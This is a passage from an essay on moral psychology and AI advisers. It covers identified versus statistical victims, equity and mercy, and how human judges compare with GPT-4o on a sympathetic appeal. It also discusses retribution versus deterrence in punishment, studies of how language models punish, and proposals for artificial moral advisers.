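Later evidence suggests that the effect is tiny or doesn't exist. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the work and found no support for the effect, which they estimated at zero to three decimal places. Gilad Feldman reports that a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results found only a weak correlation of 0.05, which fell to 0.002 when his team reanalysed the studies and allowed for publication bias. He and three others also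 failed to replicate another well-known experiment, using 2,003 Americans, in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024).

Raiyan (2026) nevertheless calls the effect one of the most robust findings in moral psychology. *Narrative over Numbers* reports that language models show it too, and that alignment training and reasoning can amplify it. If those measurements are right, models may now show the effect more strongly than people do, perhaps because charities and journalists write so much about single victims.

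### One certain death or two expected deaths

Finding out how donors behave won't tell the minister what she should do. Suppose Ruth has a disease that will certainly kill her unless the minister buys a drug. For the same price, the minister could vaccinate a thousand other people, each of whom has a 0.2% chance of dying from a different disease. The minister can't afford both. Without the vaccine, the expected number of deaths among the thousand is 1,000 × 0.002, or 2. If their risks are independent, there is a 14% chance that none of them would die, a 27% chance that exactly one would, and a 59% chance that two or more would.

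A consequentialist will choose the vaccine and can appeal, as Harsanyi did, to what everybody would have wanted in advance. If all 1,001 people had to agree on a policy before learning which of them would be Ruth, buying the drug would give each of them about a 0.2% chance of dying. Buying the vaccine would give each about a 0.1% chance, because only Ruth would die.

The philosopher Johann Frick has defended giving some priority to people in Ruth's position. He applies contractualism to risk, and asks whether the minister could justify her choice to each person separately, given the risk that person faced when she made it. If the minister buys the vaccine, Ruth can object that she will die. If the minister buys the drug, the strongest objection any one of the thousand can make is that he still has a 1 in 500 chance of dying, roughly the risk an American of about forty faces in an ordinary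 year. On this view, a thousand objections of that size don't add up to one like Ruth's, because no single person bears the combined risk.

A related argument is that risk should be shared fairly. If the minister buys the drug, nobody has more than a 0.2% chance of dying, whereas if she buys the vaccine, Ruth bears all the risk. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's reflective equilibrium, thinks this concentration of risk may matter morally, though he expects reasonable people to disagree about how much. Sharing the risk more evenly leads to one more expected death, and a critic can ask why fairness should require a policy that all 1,001 people would have voted against in advance.

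Neither argument depends on Ruth's name or face, so an anonymous patient in the next bed would have the same claim. The arguments don't justify preferring Rokia either, because many of the people in the statistics were already going hungry and had claims much like hers.

### Merely statistical people

In a 1968 essay, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send many small donations for a girl who needs an operation, but hardly notice when a shortage of tax money lets hospitals decline and a few more patients die. He attributed this to the anxiety, guilt and awe that a particular person's death evokes, most of which disappear when the death is statistical. His explanation may make us suspicious of our sympathy for Ruth. But like other debunking arguments, it needs a moral premise, in this case that there is no important difference between her and the people behind the statistics.

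Caspar Hare (not the R. M. Hare who imagined the fanatic) has argued for something close to that premise. He calls people "merely statistical" when it is true that somebody would be saved, but not true of any particular person that she would be saved. He holds that our obligations to such people are no weaker than our obligations to people we can identify.

A variation on Ruth's case supports him. Suppose that exactly two of the thousand carry a gene that makes the disease fatal. Nobody knows which two, so each of the thousand still appears to have a 0.2% chance of dying. A free blood test would identify them. If the minister does the test, she will have to choose between Ruth and two others who are just as certain to die, and she will probably save the two. She knows this before she does the test, whoever the two turn out to be. So if she buys the drug for Ruth, she does it only because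 she has not done the test. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have defended the principle that someone who knows what she would choose with full information should choose it now, and it is hard to see why the minister should do otherwise.

A contractualist could reply that the two carriers already have a claim as strong as Ruth's, even though nobody knows who they are. But then the minister should buy the vaccine if people already carry the fatal gene, and the drug if chance will pick the victims next year. Those cases seem to differ very little. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested a similar difference. They sent letters asking people to help the charity Habitat for Humanity build a house for a needy family. Some letters said the charity had already selected the family, and others said it would select one. Donors never learned which family it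 was. People gave more when the charity had already chosen, a difference few would defend after seeing both letters.

Frick doesn't think contractualism is the whole of morality, and he allows the total good to outweigh an individual's claim. If a million people each had a 0.2% chance of dying, the expected deaths would be 2,000, and his view would allow the minister to save them instead of Ruth. This makes his view much easier to accept, but it also leaves open what she should do when the expected deaths are two, or ten. The blood test suggests that Ruth's priority is weak, perhaps only strong enough to break a tie.

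### Whether the numbers count

Some philosophers think the minister should not count lives even after the test. In 1977 John Taurek imagined a drug supply that could save either one man, who needs all of it, or five people, who need a fifth of it each. He said he would toss a coin, which gives all six the same chance. He argued that if the five die, each loses one life, as the one man would, and nobody loses five. Taurek thought that anyone who says five deaths are worse than one has to say for whom they are worse. He added that the one man would do nothing wrong by taking the drug if it belonged to him, and that a stranger who gave it to him need not be doing wrong either.

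The British philosopher Derek Parfit replied that people who save the larger number do give each person equal weight, which is why more people count for more. Frances Kamm and the American contractualist T. M. Scanlon developed an argument that avoids adding up lives. If the minister could save either Ruth or one carrier, their claims would balance, and tossing a coin would be fair. If a second carrier joins the first and the minister still tosses a coin, the second carrier can complain that she decided as if he did not exist.

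Taurek could answer that the coin already gives the second carrier the same chance as everyone else. The philosopher Michael Otsuka objected that the second carrier's claim tips the balance only in combination with the first carrier's, so the argument adds claims together after all. The minister could also draw one of the three names and save that person's side, which would give the pair a two-thirds chance. Still, the complaint seems fair to me and to anyone who imagines being the second carrier, and Taurek's position becomes very hard to believe as the numbers grow, because he would apparently have the minister toss a coin between Ruth and a whole city.

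Someone who rejects Taurek's view can still accept part of Frick's, because each of the two carriers has a claim as strong as Ruth's, while a person facing a 0.2% risk does not. A developer can test separately how a model responds to identifying details and to concentrated risk. Removing Ruth's name and photograph while leaving her risk the same shouldn't change the advice on any theory discussed here. Spreading her risk over many people could reasonably change it. A model that treats the two changes alike has probably learned sympathy for identified people without learning the argument for giving weight to concentrated risk.

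### Equity, mercy and empathy

Judges meet a similar conflict when a rule that works well for most people works badly for the person in front of them. Aristotle thought that laws sometimes go wrong because they must be general, and he called the virtue that corrects them *equity*. He compared it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone. An equitable judge decides as the lawmaker would have if he had known about the case. For example, a teacher who never accepts late essays might make an exception for a student who spent the week in hospital, and whoever wrote the rule would probably agree.

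The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum connected equity with mercy in a 1993 essay that draws on the Roman writer Seneca. She argued that a judge who looks closely at how someone came to do wrong will often find pressures and bad luck that most people never face, and so become gentler. She compared this judge to the reader of a novel, who can understand a character's life from the inside and still think he acted badly.

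The psychologist Paul Bloom made the case against relying on such feelings in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy, by which he means feeling what someone else feels, to a spotlight that shows whoever is in it and leaves everybody else in the dark. One of his examples is an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about Sheri, a fictional girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. Participants could move her ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. Only about a third did so when asked to be objective, but most did when asked to imagine how she felt. Loewenstein and Small give a real example of misdirected sympathy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, hospitals needed no more blood than usual, but Americans gave so much that a large surplus went to waste.

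Bloom's argument weakens Nussbaum's position less than it first appears to. The people who moved Sheri up the list had learned nothing that made her claim stronger than the other children's. The others had feelings too, but nobody had asked the participants to imagine them. But the teacher has learned why the student missed the deadline, and can make the same exception for the next student in hospital without feeling anything for either. Attention to an individual is easiest to defend when it reveals a fact that the judge would also count in somebody else's favour. Mercy sometimes goes beyond such facts, and Nussbaum's merciful judge may have to accept that people whose stories are easy to tell will get more of it.

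### Human judges and GPT-4o on the same appeal

Courts have long been unsure how much sympathy to allow. In *Heart Versus Head*, Rachlinski (2015) points out that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the people before them, though a court held in 1897 that tears were "legitimate arguments before a jury".

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested whether judges keep sympathy for a defendant out of their decisions. They gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal, with briefs that focused on one simple issue of law. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether a weak precedent (an earlier decision on the same issue) supported the lower court, and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had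 no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent but never mentioned the defendant's character. Only 31 judges took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. They tried several prompts to make it behave more like the judges, such as telling it to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but had little success. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had given the same case to 91 students from elite American law schools and found the same pattern.

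*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, sides with the judges, arguing that if experienced judges are better at their job than students, a model that decides like a student lacks something, perhaps the ability to see when following precedent would be unjust. Posner asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" in a 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

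Judges can be better than students overall and still be worse in one respect. A defendant's sympathetic character can't change the answer to a legal question, though it might be a reason for a shorter sentence. If the judges were practising equity, they could have written that the law had not foreseen such a defendant, and another court could then have reviewed the exception or extended it to somebody else. Instead, they gave only legal reasons. Perhaps they knew that they had to, but sympathy that a judge can't admit to falls short of equity as Aristotle described it. Judging by this case, the judges were wrong to let sympathy influence them.

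This doesn't show that GPT-4o judged well. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, so a judge strongly affected by it may be giving it too much weight. Posner's explanation is that models learn from the "official story" of law, the reasons judges publish. If judges leave their sympathies out of their opinions, a model trained on those opinions will learn to ignore sympathy whether or not it should.

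A follow-up with GPT-5 used an experiment from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges decided a case about a car accident. The judges showed no sign of favouring the more sympathetic side, so the 45 percent difference may not be typical of judges. According to the law school's report of the lecture, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors of fact or law in deciding which jurisdiction's law applied, whereas the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. When a question has a correct legal answer, there is little reason to prefer the human pattern.

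Emotional appeals do affect models in some roles. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in criminal cases and found that a defendant's emotional statement could backfire, as it can with human juries, because jurors may take it as a sign of guilt. The models seem to have copied a human habit they would have done better without, since a defendant's manner is usually weak evidence of what he did.

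A wider comparison suggests that GPT-4o's formalism comes more from its instructions than from a fixed tendency. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lawyers, judges and members of the public. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. The models were also much more consistent than people, which is usually an advantage, but a judge can be consistent by refusing every exception.

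That is a serious fault in an adviser, because the teacher with the late essay needs to know how far to relax the rule. A model that behaved as Katz and Zamir describe might tell her to refuse the essay if she mentioned the school's policy, and to accept it if she asked what was fair. Developers could check for this by changing the student's excuse from a hospital stay to a football match, which should change the advice, and then by keeping the hospital stay and making his email more tearful, which should not.

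## Punishment and desert

The student who missed his deadline for a football match has no good excuse, and many teachers would say he deserves to lose some marks. People think about crimes in much the same way. A person's *desert* is what they merit because of what they did, and retributivists think it justifies punishment. Immanuel Kant thought that if the people of an island decided to leave it and go their separate ways, they should first execute the last murderer in their prison. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, thought that suffering is always bad and that a punishment must prevent something worse. He mainly had in mind *deterrence*, which means making people afraid to commit the crime.

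People will rarely ask an AI judge how to sentence a murderer. A mother may ask a chatbot how long to ground her teenage son for taking her car without permission. A retributivist would base the length on how badly he behaved, while a follower of Bentham would base it on how much punishment it would take to stop him from doing it again.

### What moves people's sentences

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, tried to find out which of these questions ordinary people answer when they choose a sentence. Asking them directly doesn't help much, because people tend to agree with every justification for punishment they are offered. So the researchers gave 336 Princeton students one short crime story each and varied the details. Some details, such as the seriousness of the crime, matter to a retributivist. Others, such as how hard the crime is to detect, matter for deterrence,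 because it takes a bigger threat to deter a criminal who expects to escape.

Students who read about a worse crime, or a worse motive for the same crime, chose an average punishment severity of 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.1 among the others. This corresponds to a prison sentence of slightly more than a year instead of several months. The details that matter for deterrence changed the average by only about a tenth of a point.

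In a second experiment, 96 students sentenced the same criminal three times, first as they saw fit, then once as a believer in desert and once as a believer in deterrence. Their own sentences averaged 3.8 and their desert sentences 3.7, so they had apparently been thinking about desert from the start. Their deterrence sentences averaged 4.8 and were higher whether the crime was easy or hard to detect, so they seem to have thought that deterrence just means harsher punishment.

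People do care about preventing crime. In a third experiment, 351 students decided how much effort a company should put into catching an embezzler and how much into preventing more embezzlement, and they assigned more to prevention. They did not increase the prevention effort when the crime was hard to detect, but they did when the embezzler was gambling with the money instead of passing it to underpaid factory workers.

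All of these participants were students at one elite university, but *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found a similar mismatch in two nationally representative samples. People supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected the results. "People don't seem to know why they punish," Carlsmith told Science News (*Why people punish*). He and his colleagues also cite evidence that supporters of the death penalty, who often say that it deters murderers, go on supporting it after learning that it does not.

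Someone like that is wrong about her own reasons, but the reasons may still be good. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), by the same three researchers, suggests that anger is not the only motive. Participants gave longer sentences for worse crimes and ignored how likely the offender was to commit another. The one exception was a man whose violence came from a brain tumour, whom they wanted to lock up to protect other people, not to give him what he deserved. They were apparently considering whether he was to blame, as a retributivist would.

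### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose a chemical firm can save $60,000 by skipping a precaution, and skipping it causes a spill that does $100,000 of damage. Regulators catch one spill in ten. If the fine equals the damage, the firm can expect to pay 0.1 × $100,000, or $10,000, so the spill is good business. To make the expected fine equal the damage, the regulators have to divide the damage by the chance of detection:

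$100,000 ÷ 0.1 = $1,000,000

Skipping the precaution would then save the firm $60,000 but expose it to an expected fine of $100,000, so the firm will take the precaution. If the regulators caught every spill, a fine of $100,000 would be enough.

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell wanted jurors to use this method to set punitive damages, the money a defendant pays on top of compensating the victim. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999), in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, tested whether jurors already think this way. They gave three cases to 699 jury-eligible people from Phoenix, Arizona. In one, a small child swallowed most of a bottle of allergy pills because the "childproof" cap did not meet the legal standard. The company had already paid $200,000 in compensation. The researchers told the jurors how often companies in such situations end up paying, and varied only that number.

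| How often companies end up paying | Punitive damages by the formula | What jurors typically awarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 | $19.8 million | $0.89 million |
| 1 case in 10 | $1.8 million | $0.97 million |
| 1 case in 5 | $0.8 million | $1.01 million |

The formula's figure falls by a factor of nearly 25 from the top row to the bottom, while the jurors' awards rise slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. The jurors might have missed the connection between detection and deterrence, since nobody explained it to them. That is less plausible for the 84 University of Chicago Law School students whom the researchers questioned next, because students there learn the theory in their first year. Yet 75% of them rejected a plan to raise penalties for tax violations in a state with too few tax inspectors. In another case, a judge cancelled the punitive damages against a grotesquely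 reckless employer because the victim had been certain to sue. The judge's decision follows from the formula, which adds nothing when detection is certain, but 84% of the students disagreed with the decision.

Schkade and his colleagues take no position on whether people are right to reject the formula. One reason to reject it is that ten spills may involve ten different firms. If nine escape and the tenth pays a million dollars, the tenth pays $900,000 for damage the others did. Knowing about a penalty in advance doesn't make it fair, so it isn't enough for an economist to reply that all ten firms took the same gamble and knew the odds. If a shop catches one thief in 200, the formula gives a fine of $10,000 for stealing a $50 shirt, and posting the fine on the door would not change what the thief deserved. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that reasoning like the formula's probably explains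 why 18th-century Britain hanged paupers for petty theft.

The formula is easier to defend when one large firm causes many spills, because the million dollars is a rough estimate of what the firm owes for the spills nobody noticed. It is harder to defend for an individual. If the mother thinks she catches her son one time in ten, the formula turns a one-week grounding into ten weeks, which would be fair only if she had good reason to think he had taken the car nine other times.

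### Mistakes by a retributivist's own standard

Baron and Ritov (1993), in *Intuitions about Penalties and Compensation in the Context of Tort Law*, asked students, retired judges, economists and others to set penalties for companies whose products had injured someone. In one version, a higher penalty would push the company to make a safer product. In another, it would lead the company to stop making the product, leaving people with less safe alternatives. Most participants chose the same penalty in both. They also didn't reduce the penalty when it was secret and the company was insured and about to close, so that it could not affect anyone's behaviour.

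Sunstein uses these results to argue that people rely on an *outrage heuristic*, choosing a penalty to match their anger at the act without considering its effects. A retributivist can partly defend these choices, because the punishment a company deserves for knowingly selling a dangerous pill does not depend on whether it later leaves the market. But when an insurer pays a secret fine for a company that is going out of business, the company loses nothing and nobody learns that it did wrong, so the fine achieves no retribution either. Even an uninsured company may recover the money by cutting wages or raising prices, which workers and customers don't deserve.

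In another of Sunstein's examples, people preferred that a company clean up its own harmless waste rather than spend the same amount cleaning up far more dangerous waste left by a company that no longer existed. Requiring people to clean up their own messes is a good everyday rule, but this company pays the same either way, so insisting on the rule here leaves people in danger without making the punishment any more deserved.

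*The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein 2024) describes an error that should trouble retributivists even more. Small groups agree closely when they rate how outrageous a company's conduct was on a scale from 0 to 6, but not when they translate that outrage into dollars. A case that rates a 6 might bring an award of $1 million, $10 million or $100 million. Discussion makes the awards larger. In a study of about 3,000 people in six-person juries, 27% of the dollar verdicts were at least as high as the highest figure any member had suggested beforehand. One jury whose members had initially suggested between $200,000 and $10 million settled on $50 million.

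Anyone who thinks equal wrongs deserve equal punishments, whatever their view of deterrence, should object when juries make different awards in cases they find equally outrageous. An AI judge could help without taking a side on retributivism, by showing jurors what other juries awarded in cases they found just as outrageous.

### Whether the guilty deserve to suffer

People tend to combine three claims about desert: that the guilty deserve to suffer, that nobody should be punished more than they deserve, and that the state may not punish the innocent. A person can consistently accept the last two without thinking it good that anyone suffers.

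The American legal philosopher Michael Moore used cases to defend the claim that the guilty deserve to suffer. In one, a rapist has an accident after his crime that leaves him with no desire to rape again, and the state could deter other men just as well by pretending to punish him. Most people still think he should go to prison, although imprisoning him would prevent no further crimes.

Moore knew that critics trace such judgments to cruelty or resentment, so he asked his readers to imagine having committed the crime themselves. A decent person would feel terrible guilt and think she deserved to suffer, and she would hardly be cruel or resentful towards herself. Moore thought that if she excused other people from the standard she applies to herself, she would be treating them as less responsible than she is. This is a good answer to the charge of cruelty. But she would probably also feel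 she had to confess, apologise and do whatever she could for her victim. It is less clear that she should also think it good for her to be in pain.

In 2004, Joshua Greene and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen argued against the idea of desert. They said that legal responsibility officially depends only on whether an offender was rational enough to understand what he was doing. But they thought that people's wish for retribution depends on a stronger belief, that the offender's choice was free of the causes that made him who he is. They imagined that scientists had chosen the genes and upbringing of a man, Mr Puppet, to produce a criminal. He kills someone in a drug deal, and he is as rational as any other killer, but many people feel that he is partly a victim. Greene and Cohen asked why it should matter that scientists planned his genes and upbringing, since nobody chooses their own. They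 concluded that punishment can be justified only by its future effects.

Many philosophers reply that a person is responsible if he acts on his own reasons, whatever caused him to have them. Others could say that Mr Puppet seems different because the scientists used him. The participants who wanted to contain the man with the tumour rather than punish him accepted that some causes remove blame. Greene and Cohen must also show that an ordinary bad childhood removes blame as a tumour does, and neuroscience can't establish that on its own.

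The philosopher Isaac Wiegman makes a debunking argument aimed more narrowly at retribution. Anger makes people want to hit back even when it will do them no good. Once a harm is done, retaliating usually only leaves the victim worse off, so an animal that retaliated only when it stood to gain would be easy to rob. An animal whose anger makes it retaliate regardless is better at deterring attacks. Wiegman argues that if anger evolved because it deters, people's feeling that retribution is good apart from its effects is not much evidence that it is.

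Parental love also evolved because of its effects, and that doesn't show that a child matters only as a carrier of genes. But a parent can point to the child's needs and their life together, whereas a retributivist who considers Moore's rapist has little to point to except the feeling that the rapist ought to suffer. The philosopher Shaun Nichols accepts this. On his view, which he calls *brute retributivism*, people don't derive the norm that wrongdoers should be punished from any deeper belief. He thinks this is no reason to give up the norm, since justification has to stop somewhere and utilitarians can't explain why pain is bad either.

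That reply is fair, but the two stopping points aren't equally secure. Nearly everyone who has been in pain agrees that it is bad, while many thoughtful people deny that a murderer's pain is good. If an adviser recommends suffering that will help nobody, it needs a reason that the person who will suffer could be expected to take seriously. A disputed feeling with a good evolutionary explanation is a weak reason.

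### Desert as a limit

None of this supports punishing the innocent. Carlsmith and colleagues note that a strict theory of deterrence doesn't require punishing the offender, or anyone at all, as long as potential criminals believe that the authorities have caught and punished him. They add that it is hard to find anyone who supports this as a policy.

Utilitarians have a practical reason not to punish the innocent. In 1955 Rawls imagined an institution called "telishment", whose officials could convict an innocent man whenever they thought it would benefit society. Everyone would fear being next, and nobody could tell whether a convict was guilty, so the institution would probably do more harm than good. Deontologists accept the conclusion but reject the reason, because framing the man would wrong him even if it stayed secret and worked. They can appeal to the right that Quinn defended, since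 the man has done nothing that gives other people a claim on his life. Because both sides agree that punishing the innocent is wrong, the rule against it is about as safe as any principle that moral argument can support.

The limit on how much to punish rests on a similar idea. A court that gives a shoplifter ten years in prison to deter other shoplifters uses most of those years of his life for other people's benefit. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed that someone can accept this limit without being a retributivist about everything. He held that a society should have punishment because it prevents crime, but he treated the questions of whom it may punish and how much as separate.

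The limit is hard to locate. Sunstein's results suggest that people agree much more about which wrongs are worse than about what penalty each deserves. Most people can therefore see that a shoplifter should get less than an armed robber, but a judge cannot determine from desert whether the robber should get three years or six. Within that range, a court can reasonably consider deterrence.

The limit on punishment should still hold if Greene and Cohen are right that nobody deserves anything, even though no sentence could then be more than an offender deserves. It would be very odd to learn that a thief was less to blame than we had thought and conclude that we may treat him more harshly. Anyone who doubts that offenders deserve to suffer has more reason to protect them from being used. A developer who treated every retributive tendency in a model as one bias, and trained them all out together,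 might remove the tendency to limit punishment along with the anger.

### Laws that people think unjust

Robinson and Darley offer a reason for respecting desert that even a utilitarian could accept. They argue that people are more likely to obey the law willingly when its punishments match their sense of justice. Robinson (2007), in *How Psychology is Changing the Punishment Theory Debate*, suggests that punishing people according to desert might control crime better than punishing to deter. He and two other colleagues later called the harm done by ignoring people's sense of justice the "disutility of injustice".

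Some historical evidence fits this. When English law hanged people for stealing goods above a certain value, juries often valued the goods below that threshold, which made the threat of hanging less frightening than it looked. Schkade and colleagues warn that jurors might similarly ignore an instruction to increase damages to account for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes.

The evidence about ordinary obedience is less direct. Carlsmith and colleagues rely on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that the best predictor of willing compliance is whether people think the law's *procedures* are fair. A court can follow fair procedures and still impose a sentence that most people think is too long. Robinson's theory does have other support. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) criticize it in *Putting Desert in Its Place* but credit it with "an impressive array of studies".

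Even if the theory is right, it supports whatever punishments the public believes are deserved. In a country where most people thought that adulterers deserved to be stoned, it would count in favour of stoning them. It also leaves open whether the guilty really deserve to suffer. But it gives an AI judge advising a legislature a good reason to report that voters will see a penalty as unjust, even if the judge thinks the voters are mistaken.

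### How language models punish

Researchers have begun to study punishment in language models. In the games used for *Outraged AI* (2025), people and four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reacted to fair and unfair divisions of money, rated their emotions, and could pay to punish an unfair division. *Outraged AI* concludes that the models gave emotion priority over cost. The ratings are only text that the models produced, so they don't show that the models felt anything. But a model that punishes regardless of cost behaves much as Wiegman thinks anger makes people behave.

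A game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) is better suited to separating retribution from deterrence. The model gives 50 points to a partner who gives nothing back. It can then give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. The game ends there, so punishing cannot teach the partner to share next time, and it destroys 36 points. A model that punishes anyway is acting as a retributivist would, though it may only have copied the habits of people who expect to meet their partners again.

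The reasons that models give for punishing don't settle whether they are seeking retribution or good consequences. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3 the personality of a highly moral person and told it that a player had kept $18 and given away $12. The model paid $5 to punish him and wrote that it wanted to "correct this imbalance" and to "reinforce fairness". The first aim fits retributivism, while the second fits Bentham's view that punishment is justified by its effects. In an example from *Agents on the Bench* (2024), a model playing a lay judge justified 54 months in prison by citing the law, the defendant's remorse, and a balance between punishment and rehabilitation, which would have supported 40 or 70 months equally well.

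*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a clearer mistake. The researchers steered models towards anger and then asked them about unrelated negligence cases, such as traffic accidents. When the models reasoned before answering, anger tended to increase both the blame and the punishment they recommended, as it does in people. Without reasoning, the effect was weaker in some models and disappeared or reversed in others. No theory of punishment justifies punishing a driver more because the judge is angry about something else.

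Carlsmith and colleagues' method would work well on a model because it doesn't rely on the model's account of its motives. A developer could vary a crime's seriousness, its chance of detection and the risk of another offence, one at a time, to see which affect the sentence. Changing only the tone of the question would show whether the user's anger affects it too. If the mother whose son took the car writes to the chatbot while furious, and gives it the same facts when she is calmer the next morning, it should suggest the same number of days.

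## Whether a judge without these tendencies would judge worse

A chatbot that suggested the same punishment whether the mother was furious or calm would be a better adviser, on that point, than most parents. A company might hope to remove other human tendencies in the same way, one by one, until its AI judge was better than any person. But such a judge might be worse at the work people want from it, leaving aside whether it would still be talking about morality.

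### An ideal observer and an artificial adviser

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that a moral statement is a statement about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them at once. It has no stake in the outcome and no passions to distort its view, and it judges consistently. In every other respect it is an ordinary person. Firth was explaining what moral words mean, not designing a machine. One critic complained that nothing in the world fits his description.

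*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that would help people come closer to their own moral standards. It starts with cases where people fall short of them. A woman who cares about the environment throws her cup in the wrong bin because she has no time to find out what it is made of. In the 1990s, outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not. The software would gather the facts, estimate the results of each option, and rank the options by how well they fit the user's own principles.

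Because the software starts from the user's principles, its verdicts would differ from one person to the next, unlike those of Firth's observer. It would favour nobody unless its user told it to, so a father who thinks parents should put their own children first could get advice based on that view. A Catholic could choose a version set up by Catholic experts. A user with no moral theory would answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out her rules from the answers. Experts would install "moral filters" to stop it from advising anyone to kill or steal.

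Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, similarly hope that AI can help people avoid ignorance, confusion and bias in decisions about kidney transplants. The case is very strong for ignorance, since someone who wants to recycle her cup loses nothing when a machine tells her which bin to use.

It is weaker where the software has to learn a user's principles from her answers. Someone who would not arrange an operation for her mother, but would not cancel one already arranged, has given two answers that may not fit together. Giubilini and Savulescu expect the adviser to disagree with its users' intuitions sometimes, and they count this as an advantage because the user can then revise either the intuition or the principle. A utilitarian who learns that she should give away half her income might decide to give a third instead, or decide that she is not a utilitarian.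 This is useful, but the adviser needs a way to decide which answers to challenge and which to adopt, so the developer still has to tell biases from principles.

They also assume that the adviser will give the same advice whenever the facts and the user's criteria are the same. Nobody has yet built such an adviser. Language models are the obvious candidates, but the ones Oh and Demberg tested changed their answers when the options were labeled differently.

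### Rules of thumb and missing facts

Giubilini and Savulescu think that emotions and intuitions often stand in for reasoning that people have no time to do, and that software could supply "the real thing". R. M. Hare would have doubted this, although he was a utilitarian. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he described two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple rules they learned as children, such as keeping promises, and feel bad when they break them. At the critical level, they work out what would be best given all the facts, and use the answer to choose which rules to live by and what to do when rules conflict.

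Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no selfishness, who would need only the critical level of moral thinking. People who try to reason like the archangel in everyday life get the facts wrong, run out of time, and find excuses for what they already wanted to do, so Hare thought they would usually do better to keep to their rules.

An AI judge has plenty of time but still lacks facts, because a chatbot usually knows only what one person has told it. If a man asks whether he may read his wife's messages because he suspects an affair, she is not there to give her side, and he can describe the marriage in whatever way makes an exception look reasonable.

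When justified exceptions are rare, following a rule can produce fewer mistakes than judging each case, even if the judgment is good. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether they may break a promise, and 50 of them have a good enough reason. A judge who always tells people to keep their promises will be wrong 50 times. A second judge examines every case and correctly identifies 90% of the good reasons and 90% of the bad ones. It rejects 5 of the 50 good reasons and accepts 95 of the 950 bad ones, so it makes 100 mistakes, twice as many as the first judge.

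The second judge would make fewer mistakes than the first if it accepted fewer than about 4.7% of the bad reasons. It would also do less harm than the first if keeping a promise that should be broken were three times as harmful as breaking one that should be kept. The first judge's mistakes would then do 150 units of harm, and the second's would do 15 + 95, or 110. So Hare's argument favours rules when good exceptions are rare and hard to recognise, and when missing one does little harm.

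In "Moral Satisficing" (2010), the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes the bolder claim that in an uncertain world a simple rule can give better results than calculation, as well as saving effort. *Satisficing* means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. In one of his favourite examples, economists compared dividing money equally among the available investments with 14 more sophisticated methods. None of the 14 did consistently better, because the estimates they relied on contained so much error. Parents who divide their time equally among their children follow a similar rule, and they are probably wise not to try to calculate which child would benefit most from the next half-hour.

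But Gigerenzer doesn't think that such rules are good in themselves. Another of his examples is the rule "if there is a default, do nothing about it". Austria counts people as willing organ donors unless they object, and almost everyone there counted as one when researchers compared countries in 2003. Germany asks people to sign up, and about 12% had. People in both countries were apparently following the same rule, and whether it helped patients who needed an organ depended on which default the law had set.

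Omission bias can be partly defended because a default may reflect what someone else knows. The son with the sick mother may know little about medicine, and if the hospital has scheduled her operation, he has some evidence that a doctor thinks it is a good idea, so it is sensible to leave the default alone. But a good AI judge could ask why the hospital scheduled the operation, and if it was a clerical error, the defence fails. The defence also doesn't apply to Lee and colleagues' paired cases, where the facts are the same in both versions.

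Hare and Gigerenzer give developers a reason to build rules into an AI judge, but not to copy the particular rules people happen to have. Giubilini and Savulescu propose building in rules as filters, such as a ban on advice to kill or steal. They accept that this ban will give the wrong answer in a few cases, but think the adviser will still be useful because most people never face such a case.

### What replaces a bias

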